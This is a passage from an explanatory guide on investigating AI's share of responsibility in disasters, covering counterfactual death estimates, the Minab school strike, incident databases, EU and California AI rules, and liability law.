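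An investigator can estimate the figure of 700 by running the old model on the preserved inputs, much as Google replayed the Turkish earthquake through its revised software. This reproduces the old forecast but doesn't show what an officer would have done with it, which records of similar nights can help estimate. If the investigator estimates from them a 60% chance that the officer would have warned 700 people and a 40% chance of only 100, the old method would have warned 460 on average. The estimated number of deaths attributed to the AI then falls from 4.5 to 0.9.

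The risks are uncertain too. People who got no warning may have lived further from the road out or been less able to walk, in which case a warning would have helped them less than estimated. If a warning lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, the estimate drops from 4.5 to 1.5. The real number of deaths will also differ from 14 by chance, especially because a flood often kills several people in one house.

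The estimate also doesn't show which deaths the AI caused. Of the 12 deaths expected among people without a warning, the old method would have prevented 4.5 (assuming it would also have warned everyone the AI did). If a family knows only that their relative got no warning, the chance that the relative would have survived under the old method is 37.5%. If the family can show that the old method would have warned their street, the chance rises to 75%. This could decide a court case, because courts in many legal systems ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm.

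### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators may wrongly blame an operator for a failure that the design made likely. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the system and the company that made it.

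One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. They made mistakes, but they were relying on a panel that misrepresented the state of the plant.

Operators can still be at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber's software was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and the company had poor procedures for keeping its drivers alert. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Both the driver and the company had failed, and an inquiry that stopped at the driver would have left the software unchanged.

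In the river town, the officer failed to open a gauge reading for 80 minutes. Somebody else had decided that one person should watch thirty rivers and that gauge readings should appear on a second screen. Another officer working under those conditions would probably have made the same mistake, but a hurried report could cover only the officer's failure.

### Blaming AI for human decisions: the Minab school

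The opposite mistake is to blame AI for what people decided. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to Iranian officials cited in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Like the near miss over the Chinese ship, this happened in wartime, and few recent cases have caused so much argument about AI's share of the responsibility.

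Baker (2026) argues in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that early coverage was wrong to focus on whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had chosen the school as a target. American targeting used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Maven's most important AI recognises objects in images and is older than today's chatbots. Palantir added language models in late 2024 so that analysts could search and summarise reports.

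According to Baker, the fatal error was in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still classed the building as military although it had been a school, separate from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, since 2016 at the latest. People had failed to update the record, and others had built a process that left little time to notice the error. By 2024 the army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and twenty soldiers sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each. Baker therefore holds people responsible but still considers the technology relevant, because they chose it for its speed.

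*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also points to human analysts, but the details it reports fit Baker's argument about speed less well. Former officials said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. If so, reviewers may have had much longer than 72 seconds. They could also have asked for image-comparison software to look for changes at the site. It is unclear whether anyone did, but more use of AI might have saved the school.

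A later account, which The Decoder attributes to the Los Angeles Times, adds that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share information.

Accounts of what the AI did that day conflict. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists, but the source had an obvious interest in denying it. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. None of these accounts establishes that Claude or Maven suggested this building as a target.

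| Question | What the evidence supports so far |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the strike? | The United States, according to a preliminary military inquiry and a UN fact-finding mission; the administration has not directly accepted responsibility |
| Was the building a school? | Yes, and satellite pictures show that it had been separate from the base for about ten years |
| Why was it a target? | Probably the outdated database label, according to press accounts of the preliminary inquiry |
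| Did Maven or Claude select, rank or describe it? | Not established |
| Did the pace of AI-supported targeting prevent a check? | Plausible, but not established |
| How many people died? | More than 150; published totals run up to about 180 |

The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, and that this went beyond negligence to recklessness. The US government rejected the report. If the mission is right, an old database label only partly explains the strike, and investigators also need to find out where the intelligence about the commander came from.

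The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports citing US officials had by then blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Futurism, the military was investigating in March whether AI models had contributed, but officials were already saying that the strike was ultimately human error, whatever the inquiry found. People are responsible for every strike, but that conclusion is premature because an investigator still needs to know whether the software made their error more likely.

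Similar errors happened before AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had worked out the wrong location for another building and the military's database did not show that the embassy had moved. Baker describes how each review relied on the one before, so nobody checked the original mistake despite the many approvals. On the night of the bombing, an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts, but the strike went ahead.

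The Minab label would have been wrong even without Maven. But US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a slower campaign might have given somebody time to check newer images. Another possible cause, unrelated to software, is that the Pentagon had made a 90% cut to the programme that maintained lists of places not to strike (MacCleery, 2026, *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*). To estimate AI's contribution, an investigator would have to separate the effects of the pace, the cuts and the outdated label, which the public evidence does not allow.

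A relief agency could make the same error with an old map that shows a new care home as a warehouse. An AI system that used the map to plan evacuations would leave the residents off every list. A clerk working by hand would do the same, but might work slowly enough for someone to mention the care home.

### What incident databases can and cannot count

An investigator can search public databases for similar past incidents. In the AI Incident Database, editors group news reports about the same event into a numbered entry, which names the parties that allegedly built and used the system and those it allegedly harmed. The OECD's AI incident monitor is more automated, using software to collect and classify news stories.

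The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident records have different weaknesses, as their entries on the Idaho weather map with invented towns illustrate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* links three news reports and carries a machine-made classification that gives "AI" as the main cause. The classification has no way to record the human decisions behind the map. The OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* includes an AI-written explanation of why the case is an incident. The explanation refers to "realized harm", although the only harms it describes are lost trust and possible danger in a future emergency.

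The AI Incident Database lists Maven and Claude as "alleged" implicated systems in the Minab strike. The word "alleged" is accurate, but someone who copies the entry into a spreadsheet to count the cases involving each company could easily drop it.

The number of reports attached to an entry is a poor guide to its importance. The entry on the school strike had two reports, the one on the Idaho map had three, and one about the navigation app Waze directing drivers into wildfires in 2017 had 22.

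Counts of entries cannot give failure rates either. Calculating a rate requires the number of failures and the number of times people used the system, but these databases include only some failures and don't record how often people used each system. Suppose one dispatch system handles a million calls and makes 50 serious errors, of which reporters discover ten. Another handles 100,000 calls and makes 20 serious errors, of which reporters discover two. The first system would have five times as many entries as the second, even though its error rate is only a quarter as high.

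Reporters also have little reason to cover near misses, or AI that performed no better than the old method. A rising count of entries may mean that AI is failing more, that more people use it, or that reporters have become more interested. An agency can still use the entries for ideas when it traces how its own outputs might cause harm. To calculate a failure rate, it needs its own logs of every use, including those where nothing went wrong.

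### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that sort emergency calls or dispatch crews as high-risk. For high-risk systems, it mostly gives separate duties to the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, which here is the agency using the system.

| Subject | Supplier | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the system to record events automatically, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Does the same with the logs it controls |
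| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and stay aware of automation bias | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the national authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, or 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure | Tells the supplier immediately |

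A supplier must report without waiting for the deadline once it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

These rules would help an investigator, but they leave gaps. Six months is short, given that Google took more than two years to explain its earthquake alerts in Turkey. The logs might also record what a dispatch system recommended but not what appeared on the dispatcher's screen. An agency should keep more records than the law requires, and keep them longer, as far as privacy law allows.

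An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as dispatch software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on dispatch centres before December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency that wants these protections for a flood-forecasting model, which is usually not high-risk, has to write them into its contract.

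### California's different approach

The EU rules depend mainly on what a system is for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead applies to the developers of the largest general-purpose models. These developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They send the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to floods and fires.

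Despite that address, the law would seldom cover the failures in this flood. It defines critical safety incidents narrowly, as events like a model theft that leads to injury or a developer's loss of control over a model that leads to death. A small company's dispatch software that sent an ambulance to the wrong street would not qualify. The European law would cover that software but might not cover a general chatbot that an officer used without permission, because the chatbot's maker never meant it for dispatch.

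### Who may be liable

The supplier, the agency and the individual official may each be liable for compensation under different rules, and reporting duties do not determine which of them must pay. Courts have decided few cases about AI in disasters.

Claims against suppliers should become easier in the European Union under a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm too difficult to prove, a court may presume it in some circumstances.

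It is less clear when a forecasting model is defective, because every model misses some floods. A court might compare the model with the supplier's promises, competing models or the method it replaced. A supplier that sells only forecasts, not the software, may also argue that it provides information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The European Commission proposed a separate law on proving fault in AI cases but withdrew the proposal in 2025, which left those claims to national courts. In the United States, the lawsuits against Omnilert may help to show how far a supplier can defend itself by arguing that people were supposed to check its alerts.

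Government agencies often have legal immunity. After fishermen drowned in a storm off New England in 1980, their families sued the US government over a poor forecast and a weather buoy it had failed to repair. The families won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986) because the law protects the government when its employees make policy judgements, such as how to spend a limited maintenance budget. Choosing an AI forecasting system could well count as a policy judgement.

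The protection is weaker when an employee breaks a specific, mandatory rule, as the US Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A federal agency that requires officers to check a gauge before every decision may therefore be easier to sue when an officer skips the check. This gives agencies a reason to keep their safety rules vague. State and local governments have their own immunities, and other countries have different rules.

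Officials can face criminal charges. Before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a senior civil protection official publicly reassured residents about a series of small tremors. A court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's conviction for some of the deaths, with a shorter, suspended sentence. The case depended on whether particular residents had stayed indoors because of what they heard. The flood investigator has to answer the same kind of counterfactual question. How a court would treat an official who had passed on an AI system's reassurance in good faith remains unsettled.
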